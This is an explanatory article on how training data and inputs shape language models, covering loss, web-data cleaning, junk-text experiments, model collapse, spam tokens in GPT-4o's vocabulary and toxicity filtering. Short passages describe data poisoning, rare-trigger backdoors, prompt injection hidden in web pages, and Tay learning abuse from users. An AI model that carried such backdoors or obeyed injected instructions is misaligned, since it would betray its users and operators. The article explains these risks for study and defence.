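# Garbage In, Garbage Out: How Training Data and Manipulated Inputs Shape the Behaviour of Generative Models

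## How data and inputs shape what a generative model does

Early programmers coined the saying "garbage in, garbage out" for machines that did not learn. It means that faulty input produces faulty output. People now apply it to generative models, programs that produce text or images after training on very large collections of examples. Bad material can reach such a model through its training data, where it affects what the model learns, or through what users and operators supply to the finished model.

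### Where the saying comes from

Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reprints an article from The Hammond Times of Indiana, dated 10 November 1957, that lists the phrase among the new terms of the Army's computer staff. This contradicts the usual account, which credits the phrase to George Fuechsel, an IBM programmer and instructor. SC World's *Concerns over AI data quality gives new meaning to the phrase*, for instance, states as fact that Fuechsel coined it in the early 1960s.

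Fuechsel's own claim starts later and was never firm. According to Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?*, Fuechsel wrote in a 2004 blog comment that the phrase had come up in a course for IBM customers in 1958 or 1959. He had believed ever since that he coined it, but then asked, "Did I?" An anonymous editor credited Fuechsel on Wikipedia in 2007, a book repeated the credit three years later, and Wikipedia then cited the book. Fuechsel may well have come up with the phrase independently, but nobody knows who used it first. According to World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out*, the abbreviation GIGO plausibly imitates the accounting terms LIFO and FIFO (last in, first out; first in, first out).

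To Specialist William Mellin, the programmer in the 1957 article, garbage meant bad programming: "If the programmer made mistakes the machine will make mistakes." By 1961 newspapers were also using the phrase for bad data. Both uses described programs with fixed rules. If a clerk enters 400 hours instead of 40 in a payroll program that multiplies hours by an hourly rate, that payslip will be ten times too high, but the other payslips will be correct, the program will be unchanged, and anyone can find the mistake by working backwards. Word Histories also reprints a December 1961 letter to the Los Angeles Times, whose writer complained that data-processing people hid behind "Gigo" when a proper system should include controls on its results.

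### What next-token training rewards

A language model has no payroll rule that someone wrote down. It has weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, and the training data determine their values. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that really did come next. The quantity it tries to lower is the loss. For a text of $m$ tokens,

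$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

that is, the negative sum of the log probabilities of each token given those before it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that this sum is also the log probability of the whole text, so a good next-token predictor is at the same time a model of which texts occur. Truth does not enter the formula anywhere.

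Suppose 100 texts in the training data contain the words "Seen from the Moon, the Great Wall of China is". Seventy continue with "invisible" and thirty, wrongly, with "visible". Let the model assign probability $q$ to "visible" and $1-q$ to "invisible". The average loss at that position is $-0.7\ln(1-q) - 0.3\ln q$.

| Probability given to the falsehood | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
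| 30% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.7/(1-q) = 0.3/q$, so the loss is lowest at $q = 0.3$. A model that almost never produced the falsehood would have a higher loss than one that produced it half the time. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes log loss as a coverage metric because a model must cover as much of its reference text as it can, including the errors, to score well.

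If the finished model draws its next token at these probabilities, it will complete the sentence falsely about 30% of the time. Operators can change that with a setting called temperature, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. The falsehood rate drops to about 16% at $T = 0.5$ and about 1% at $T = 0.2$. But if the falsehood is the more likely completion, lowering the temperature makes it more frequent, so a 60% error rate rises to 69% at $T = 0.5$.

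The 30% is also an average over many kinds of pages. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked each event as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. Earlier text therefore helps predict whether later statements are false, and a model can lower its loss by using it. As a result, a model can answer the same question more truthfully after text from an encyclopedia than after text from a conspiracy forum.

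Real networks do not always match the frequencies in their training data as the formula suggests. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct derivation and once with a wrong one. Pure frequency matching would give the correct version 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. With four different random errors for every correct derivation, the correct one still got 36%, compared with the 20% that frequency matching would give it. But when the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct version got 49%, no better than matching. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Training thus partly discounted random errors but generally did not discount consistent ones.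 The exception was a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication, which was partly discounted, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a pretrained model whose probabilities match its data must get some facts wrong, even if every training text is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect false answers on at least 20% of birthday questions, because a model cannot learn a pattern from one mention of an arbitrary date.

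### Which stages change the weights

Pretraining alone yields a base model, which continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents both stages for an unusually open family of models, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports how much data went into the 7-billion-parameter model. Pretraining used 6 trillion tokens, and a further stage of the same kind used 100 billion. The developers then made the conversational version by training on about 2.2 million example dialogues and about 260,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse. A last round of reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, used roughly 105,000 prompts.

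| Stage | What goes in | Changes the weights? | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books, code | Yes | Into every later stage, unless training overrides it |
| Post-training | Example dialogues, ranked answers, scored attempts | Yes | For all users of that version |
| Fine-tuning | A smaller dataset for one purpose | Yes | For all users of the fine-tuned copy |
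| Context | Developer instructions, conversation, retrieved pages, stored notes | No | For that conversation |

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often by a customer rather than the original developer. It can change how the model behaves on subjects the training examples don't cover. When a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples and becomes harmful more broadly, this is called emergent misalignment.

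The context is everything the model receives when it answers, starting with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. It affects the output without changing the weights, through the condition in the loss formula, "given those before it". If the context includes a page saying the Great Wall is visible, the probability of "visible" rises, then falls back when the context is cleared. The model's own earlier words are also part of the context, so a false sentence early in an answer becomes input for the rest. Some products save notes between conversations and load them again later, so a bad input can affect later conversations without any training.

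When a bot keeps learning from its users, its context also becomes training data. What one person types changes the weights or stored phrases that the bot uses to answer someone else, and nobody checks the material first. The usual example is Microsoft's Tay, which began posting abuse within a day of its release in 2016. Most assistants learn from users more slowly, and the conversations are selected before training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that 302,406 of the 2.1 million examples in the Olmo dialogue collection come from WildChat, a dataset of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

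### Four kinds of bad material

Junk text carries little information. It includes spam, clickbait, trivial posts and the gibberish that a web crawler collects when it decodes a page wrongly. Toxic text is abusive, hateful or threatening, and developers usually look for it with an automatic classifier. False text is often well written, so a quality filter (a rule or classifier that decides which documents enter the training data) may accept it as readily as it accepts an encyclopedia. Planted text is added by somebody who wants to change how a model behaves, and such a poisoned document can look entirely harmless.

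The labels junk, toxic, false and planted overlap. An abusive post may be accurate, and a planted page may be false, toxic or neither. The labels matter because a screen for one kind misses the others, and because the kinds do different damage. Random junk mostly wastes training effort, while a planted falsehood tends to be consistent, and the models in Krestnikov's experiments did not discount consistent falsehoods. The list is also incomplete. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that ordinary writing about how AI systems behave is partly self-fulfilling in the models that train on it, and most such writing fits none of the four labels.

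### Intended use, and behaviour that is learned or prompted

Whether an output counts as garbage depends on the system's intended use, as defined by the purpose and limits its developer or operator has set. A threatening letter is a fault if a customer-service bot writes it, but not if it comes from a tool for crime novelists. The same applies to summaries. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines how models summarise a document that presents a doubtful claim as proven. Some outputs insert a word such as "falsely", some append a correction, and some convey the opposite of what the document claims. The paper attributes this to alignment training. A reader who wanted the truth might welcome the correction, but for someone who needed to know what the document said, the summary is wrong even though the corrected claim is true.

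A model may produce a harmful output because of what it learned or because somebody told it to. Suppose a chatbot says that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. If it repeats this myth in a fresh conversation, across many phrasings and without special instructions, the weights are the likely source, and the fix is to change the training. If it does so only after a user asks it to play someone who believes the myth, the context is the source, and retraining on cleaner data may change nothing. A third party can also hide such an instruction in a web page that the system reads, which is called prompt injection.

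The effects of training data and inputs overlap. A prompt can only draw on abilities learned in training, so a model trained on data without insults would be poor at producing them on request. Normal output in a fresh conversation does not show that the training data is sound, because the model may have learned a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

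### Why output quality does not track input quality

In a fixed payroll program, twice as many wrong entries make twice as many wrong payslips. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of bad data on language models by mixing random tokens into the training text of small GPT-2 models. Loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when 5% of the data was noise, and by about 1% when 20% was noise. Gibberish almost never begins the way real text does, so learning to continue it barely affects a model's predictions on real text. Loss is an imperfect guide to performance, though, as one model with a lower loss did about 1.5% worse on later classification tasks.

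Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, fitted a formula to a similar experiment, in which they scrambled half the tokens in a chosen share of documents. The part of the loss that depends on data is $B/(D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma})$, where $D$ is the amount of data and $Q$ the share left intact. For next-token prediction, $\gamma$ was about 0.40, so corrupting half the documents raises that part of the loss by only about 32%. The researchers interpret this as robustness. But $\beta$ was also about 0.40, so deleting those documents would raise the loss by about the same amount. This suggests that the scrambled text was useless for training but did little further harm.

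Post-training further changes the relation between training data and output, because it does not aim to match the frequencies of web text. Kalai and colleagues credit it with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that base models copy from their data. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards. So the 30% rule describes a base model, and an assistant built on it may repeat the falsehood far less often. The assistant may also do worse in other respects, since tests that give no credit for "I don't know" reward confident guessing. A change in answers also does not show that the underlying material has gone. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions and finds a change in how models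 read out what they represent.

Generalisation can make a model better than the sources it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on chess games by players rated no higher than 1000, and at a temperature near zero it played at about 1500. Different weak players make different blunders, so choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote among them, though it cannot remove a mistake that most of them make. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to less diversity in its data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this averaging out of errors skill denoising and add two other ways a model can surpass its sources, skill selection and skill generalisation.

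Rare triggers have the opposite effect and let a very small amount of bad data do great damage. The training loss depends on what follows a given context, and a planted document can supply a context that occurs nowhere else. If a nonsense word appears only in poisoned documents, the model can learn what comes after it only from those documents, whether they make up a tenth of the training data or a millionth.

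## Screening out low-quality and machine-written training text

Much of the raw text for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages, and developers discard most of it. To build the public dataset FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues (2024) reduced 96 snapshots of the archive to 15 trillion tokens of English. Most pipelines include the five steps below, though other developers order them differently or repeat some of them.

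### The cleaning steps and what they let through

Text extraction strips out menus, scripts and page layout and keeps what looks like the main text. It often garbles tables and formulas, and it can leave in spam inserted into a legitimate page. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a page from mC4, a multilingual dataset whose makers had already cleaned it. Most of the page is an ordinary Chinese news article, but its beginning and end are full of spam, and one lottery phrase occurs 67 times.

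The next filters check length and repetition. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model, which many later pipelines reuse, reject a page if it has fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, if its average word is shorter than three characters or longer than ten, or if it repeats too many lines and phrases. These rules remove wrongly decoded gibberish and lists of search keywords, but also some poems and price lists. Because they measure only form, they let through worthless pages written in normal sentences.

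Language detection uses a small classifier that scores each page for each language. FineWeb kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. Each page gets one label, so a mostly English page can include paragraphs in other languages. Short texts and closely related languages often get the wrong label. This affects languages with little text most, because a few mislabelled pages make up a large part of their collections.

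Deduplication removes copies. Comparing every page with every other would take too long, so FineWeb used a method called MinHash. It cuts each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 short fingerprints from them. The chance that two pages agree on any one fingerprint equals $s$, the share of their combined sequences that occur in both. The fingerprints form 14 groups of eight, and two pages count as duplicates if all eight match in at least one group, which happens with probability

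$$P = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

The chance that two pages are matched as duplicates is 5% if they share half their five-word sequences, 77% if they share three quarters, and over 99.9% if they share nine tenths. Deduplication therefore removes near-copies but keeps loosely similar pages. A language model can rewrite one article a hundred times with few five-word sequences in common, and deduplication will keep all hundred versions. It will also keep an advertising phrase that appears on a thousand otherwise different pages.

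Removing more duplicates can make training text worse. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated across all crawl snapshots at once, they removed about 90% of one old snapshot, and the remaining 10% was worse training text than what they had removed. Good pages tend to be copied and to reappear in later crawls, so deduplication can remove them while keeping junk pages that appear only once.

Of the five steps, only the quality classifier responds to what a page is about. For a stricter version of FineWeb, a language model graded about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to imitate the grades. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more removed 92% of the dataset. Such a classifier favours pages that resemble textbooks, so it accepts well-written falsehoods, planted documents in the same style and fluent machine-written text. None of the steps reliably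 removes toxic text either. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) classed 2.1% to 4.1% of pages as toxic in web collections that included FineWeb and another cleaned dataset, C4.

### The "brain rot" experiments

Some junk gets through any pipeline. Random tokens did little harm in the experiments by Ru and colleagues, but most junk on the web is readable. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how training on the kind of posts people scroll through affects models. They gave four finished models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, further next-token training (continual pretraining) on Twitter/X posts, drawn from a collection of about a million written between 2021 and 2023. They then briefly trained each model on 5,000 example instructions, so that a failure to follow requests would not distort the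 tests.

The researchers defined junk in two ways. The first definition, based on engagement, covered posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Its control set consisted of posts of more than 100 tokens with no engagement. The second definition, based on content, covered clickbait, conspiracy theories, spam and boasts about lifestyle. GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts by content and agreed with human judges on 76% of a sample. Each junk and control set contained about 1.22 million tokens, and training made three passes over it.

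The headline figures are for Llama 3 8B and junk defined by engagement. As the share of junk rose from 0 to 100%, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, fell from 72.1% to 57.2% when the model reasoned step by step. On RULER-CWE, in which a model must pick out the most common words in a long text, the score fell from 83.7 to 52.3. The ARC-Challenge loss was 0.9 points at 20% junk, 2.8 at 50% and 8.0 at 80%, so nearly half of the total loss came as the share rose from 80% to 100%. Junk defined by content did less damage. It lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 8.9 points when it made up the whole training set, but caused no loss once a fifth of the posts were good ones. A developer who removes most junk but misses some is therefore much better off than one who removes none.

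Llama 3 8B was also the most sensitive of the four models. The same change from control posts to engaging junk lowered the three Qwen models' ARC-Challenge scores by 3.9 to 6.7 points. Scores on a personality questionnaire were even less consistent. Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on control posts and to 75.7 after training on junk, while Qwen2.5 7B's stayed near 1 throughout.

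After training on engaging junk (short, popular posts), Llama 3 8B got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong, and it answered about 75% of those without working through the problem. After training on short posts regardless of popularity, it got 402 wrong, and only 30% of those answers lacked reasoning. So brevity explains part of the effect, and popularity adds to it. When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, the gap between junk and control on ARC-Challenge was 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 points when they selected by length alone. Length mattered more than popularity for handling long texts.

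It is unclear why popularity should matter. The short, popular posts were more negative in tone than the control posts, but their vocabulary was about as varied. They also included fewer exact copies (5.1% against 14.1%), so deduplication would remove a larger share of the control posts. Xing and colleagues suggest screening by engagement, which works for developers who have a platform's own data, but text extracted from web pages seldom includes like counts. A 50-word minimum would reject each of the short posts individually, but it would not reject a page that displays forty of them.

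The damage was hard to undo. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answers raised its error rate, although criticism from a stronger model helped. Training it on 50,000 example instructions, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, narrowed its gap with the original model from 20.0 to 17.3 points on ARC-Challenge, from 22.9 to 9 points on RULER as a whole, and from 27.4 to 17.4 points on safety. Its handling of long texts largely recovered, but its reasoning hardly did. More training on clean web text helped less than the instructions. The comparison is with the original model, not a control model given the same instructions, so the repair itself may have caused part of the remaining gaps.

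Further tests on Llama 3 8B with other training text show that junk did not cause the whole decline. The last column gives a risk score for answers to harmful requests, where higher is worse.

| Text used for further training | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER, all tasks | Safety risk (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
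| Ordinary web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Further training on ordinary web pages alone lowered the model's ARC-Challenge score by 10.6 points, compared with 20 points after training on junk. Random posts lowered it no more than web pages did, but Twitter/X posts as such did harm performance on long texts. Safety worsened even in the control groups. When junk was defined by content, the risk score was 83.8 after high-quality posts and 84.4 after junk, so almost all of the increase came from the further training itself.

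The learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) also matters. When it was one tenth as large, the gap between junk and control on RULER shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. Larger models may also be affected. Llama 3 70B lost 5.0 points on ARC-Challenge when tested without step-by-step reasoning, but that test had no control group.

The 1.22 million tokens are about one five-millionth of the 6 trillion used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They had such a large effect because the model saw them last and they were not mixed with other text. The same posts scattered through pretraining might have almost no effect, and Xing and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Their result matters most to developers who update a finished model with new social media text, and it is a good reason to test the model before and after each update.

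### Model collapse

Training on machine-written text from the web might also cause errors to build up from one generation of models to the next. Shumailov and colleagues popularised this idea as "model collapse" in a 2024 Nature paper. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new copy on the output of the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare material disappeared first, and later the text stopped making sense.

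A normal distribution shows why. Draw $n$ samples from it, compute their mean and variance, and treat the distribution with those values as the new model. Then draw $n$ samples from that model, fit again, and repeat. Each round's fit measures the spread around the mean of its own sample, which always lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. The fitted variance is therefore slightly too small on average:

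$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2\right] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_t^2$$

With $n = 100$, each round loses 1% of the variance, so after 100 rounds $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ is left. If the mean hasn't moved, the chance of drawing a value at least three of the original standard deviations away from it falls from 1 in 370 to 1 in 1.4 million.

The 37% is an average over many runs, raised by a few that keep unusually high variance. In a typical run, only about 13% of the variance is left. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, the standard small-sample correction, keeps the average constant, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks to about 36% of its original value because random errors multiply from round to round. The mean also drifts. Without this correction, its expected squared distance from the starting point by round 100 is 63% of the original variance, exactly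 the share that the fitted distribution has lost on average. The final distribution is therefore too narrow and probably centred in the wrong place.

All of this assumes that each round discards the earlier data. If each round instead adds its 100 new samples to all the earlier ones, including the original real data, and fits the combined data, round $t$ multiplies the expected variance by $1 - 1/(nt^2)$. The sum of the $1/t^2$ terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, however long the process runs, so with $n = 100$ the total loss of expected variance never exceeds about 1.6%. A small, steady supply of real data also limits the loss.

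| Data in each round | Expected variance left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100 samples from the latest model | 37% |
| 90 samples from the latest model and 10 fresh real ones | 95% |
| All earlier data and 100 new samples from the latest model | 98% |

Experiments with real networks support this. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original text in each generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, proved for linear regression that the error stays below a fixed limit when data accumulates. They then trained small language models and generators of images and molecules, which got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data and stayed stable when it was added. Accumulation is the more realistic assumption because new web pages add to the old ones rather than replacing them. However, a developer with a fixed training budget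 has to sample from the growing pool of data, and the share of real data in that sample can fall.

In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions that developers would avoid. Kang and colleagues trained over a thousand language models that year to compare kinds of machine-written text. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third web text rephrased by a model and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch gave worse results on many subjects, and mixtures containing such text showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. These experiments covered a single generation of training, so they cannot rule out gradual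 deterioration over many generations.

Xing and colleagues still list the forgetting of rare material as a consequence of generated text on the web, but evidence from real crawls is reassuring so far. Penedo and colleagues found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", became much more common in crawls made after its release. Models trained on those crawls did no worse than models trained on older ones.

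For a developer, the origin of machine-written text matters more than its total amount. Rephrasing keeps the facts and variety of a human source, whereas free generation draws on what the generating model already assigns high probability. No cleaning step can reliably separate the two afterwards, but developers can record the source of text they generate themselves and keep crawls from before 2023, which contain very little modern machine-written text.

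### Spam phrases in a model's vocabulary

Bad text can affect a model before pretraining starts by shaping its vocabulary, the model's fixed list of tokens. A program builds this list from a large sample of text by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into one token until the list is full. Spammers post identical phrases on thousands of sites, so whole advertising slogans become single tokens if the sample is poorly cleaned.

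This happened to the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept for later models, including GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues worked with a panel of six experts to examine its roughly 1,650 Chinese tokens of more than two characters, and classed 27.7% as online gambling and 13.2% as adult content. *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that the later conference version of the study gives a lower combined figure, just over 23%. The share rises steeply with token length, because ordinary Chinese contains few long phrases that recur word for word. Of the 100 longest Chinese tokens, 96 relate to gambling, pornography or pirated video, according to *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no such tokens.

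Spam is much rarer in the training data than in the vocabulary, which these percentages describe. The researchers estimated its share of the data from the order of the vocabulary list, where more frequent phrases generally come earlier. On mC4, where they could measure the true share, the method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, compared with an actual 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages connected with a single adult film performer made up about 0.5% of the Chinese text. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that figure, and the text used to build the vocabulary may differ from the text used to train the model.

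As a result, models handle these phrases badly. GPT-4o repeated normal Chinese tokens correctly 96% of the time, but polluted ones only 54% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, which uses the older vocabulary, repeated both kinds perfectly. A model receives each token as a number, not a string of characters, so if a token almost never occurred in training, the model has little chance to learn what the number stands for.

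In 2026 the phrases began appearing unprompted. *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, a January post by Ryan_Rosztoczy1, reported lottery slogans in messages from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in code it had written to a file. Other developers soon described similar output. According to 爱范儿, OpenAI acknowledged the problem in July and expected future models to fix it, but from August gambling phrases appeared at the end of automatically generated chat titles. On 16 October Pinheiro, who had been talking with ChatGPT in Portuguese about creativity, received a phone notification containing the characters 彩在线, which resemble the wording of online lottery services. A thread about gambling phrases in chat titles was still active on OpenAI's community forum on 27 November.

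The vocabulary makes such output possible because a single wrong token can print an entire slogan, but this doesn't explain why the model chooses that token. 爱范儿 proposes that the model writing the titles sometimes fails to stop when the title is complete and continues with a token that has no meaning for it. Many spam tokens are like this because cleaning removed the spam before pretraining. One malformed title supports the idea that the model fails to stop, because it also contained a fragment of the model's private reasoning about how many words to use.

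The second half is doubtful. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight models to translate 50 unusual Chinese tokens. The models recognised some of them, including an adult one, so those had occurred in training, but they did not recognise many others. Recognised tokens tended to have more search hits on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Some of the GitHub pages were spam, and others were lists of banned phrases compiled for content moderation. A token missing from the training text should also be among the least likely outputs, because next-token training lowers the probability of every token that did not come next.

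In the developers' logs, many of the phrases appear in the middle of a request to an outside tool, between the tool's name and the label for its data format. OpenAI's published message format for its open-weight models has a control marker at that point, so the model may have produced the phrases instead of the marker. One developer in the forum thread *Is ChatGPT hacked?* had set the maximum number of tool calls to zero. After removing that setting and one other, the developer could not reproduce the fault, but acknowledged that this might be chance.

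OpenAI has not published a cause. One Codex user saw the phrases with GPT-5.3 but not GPT-5.2 on the same task, while another developer got them from a chat version of GPT-5.2. Accounts also conflict on whether other companies' models produce them. 爱范儿 reports that models with clean vocabularies never do, but a reply in the forum thread *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* says Google's Gemini and others do too. OpenAI can filter the titles after the model has written them, and 爱范儿 suspects it already does, since the phrases became rarer in September. Replacing the vocabulary would take far more work, because a model's weights are tied to its list of tokens and would need retraining.

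## Deciding whether to remove toxic and harmful training text

The usual cleaning steps don't remove toxic text, so a developer who wants it gone has to add a filter. A base model imitates its training data, so less abuse in the data should mean less abuse in the output. But a model trained on little abuse may fail to recognise it, which matters if the model will moderate a forum or check its own answers. Filters also make mistakes, and when they discard a page, they discard everything else on it.

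### The trade-off in base models

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4 and of the Pile, a collection that also includes books, code and research papers. They identified toxic documents with Perspective, a classifier trained on forum comments that scores text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). They gave each model prompts that tend to draw out abusive text, and fine-tuned copies of it to spot toxic posts and to answer questions. The table shows the change relative to a model trained on all of C4.

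| Documents removed | Data left | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

A moderate filter, which removed documents that scored above 0.7, cut toxic output by about a quarter and recognition of toxicity by less than 2%. The strictest filter halved toxic output, but it discarded 39% of the data and more than tripled the loss in recognition. The inverse filter in the last row, which removes the least toxic documents, produced the best model for recognising toxicity, and Longpre and colleagues recommend such a filter to developers building a moderation tool. They used Perspective both to select the documents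 and to score the output, so neither measurement would include abuse that Perspective fails to detect.

Some of the decline in question answering may come from having less text, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this on much smaller models. Removing the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic or hateful reduced the models' measured bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much. In that experiment, then, performance fell because there was less text, but the reduction in bias depended on removing toxic text. However, the inverse filter removed 8% of C4 and question answering still improved.

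Toxic text is often high quality in other respects. Of the sources in the Pile, books had the most profanity and sexual content, and also scored near the top for quality. This helps explain why a quality filter can't replace a toxicity filter. When Longpre and colleagues removed low-quality documents from C4, the resulting models answered questions better but produced 7% to 11% more toxic output.

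Developers can also rewrite toxic passages and keep the rest of the page. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that finds toxic spans in a document and rephrases them. The method lowered a GPT-2 model's probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18. The BabyLM researchers had less success with rewriting. It slightly improved performance but barely reduced bias, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

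### Adding toxic text on purpose

All these results describe base models, but most people use post-trained models. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined pretraining and post-training together. The researchers trained Olmo-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice. They kept the amount of clean text the same, so a loss of clean text could not explain any differences between the versions.

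Their hypothesis concerns how a model represents concepts. As a model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. Many concepts correspond to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. But a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

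$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here each $v$ is a direction of length 1, so $E_i$ ranges from 0, when a concept is perpendicular to all the others, to 1, when it lies on the same line as another. Suppressing toxicity by pushing the activations away from its direction also moves them along every overlapping direction. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, a push of one unit moves the activations 0.8 units along the direction that overlaps most, and the model loses something unrelated to toxicity.

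To see how data affects entanglement, the researchers trained a toy model to store 12 artificial patterns in only four dimensions. The highest entanglement among 12 directions in four dimensions cannot be less than 0.43, but the well-represented patterns averaged about 0.8. A pattern that was rare in the training data had higher entanglement, which fell towards that average as the researchers added examples of it. By analogy, a model trained on filtered text might store toxicity in a direction that it shares with more common concepts.

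Li and colleagues measured entanglement directly only in the toy model. For Olmo-1B they used probes, simple linear classifiers that predict from the activations whether a text is toxic. A more accurate probe indicates that the model separates toxic from harmless text more clearly. They trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, on 8,960 statements that people had labelled. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. The gain was small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with especially accurate probes, and the next step relies on those heads.

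That step was steering, which shifts the activations of the 30 best heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The table gives toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages the model's general ability.

| Steering | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
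| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model because it had learned to continue text as 4chan users do. With steering, it was less toxic than the clean model, which fits the idea that steering had a clearer direction to push against. The 4chan model was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with strong steering, and the weak steering did much less damage. Strong steering did a lot of damage to the 4chan model, though, with a loss of 3.23.

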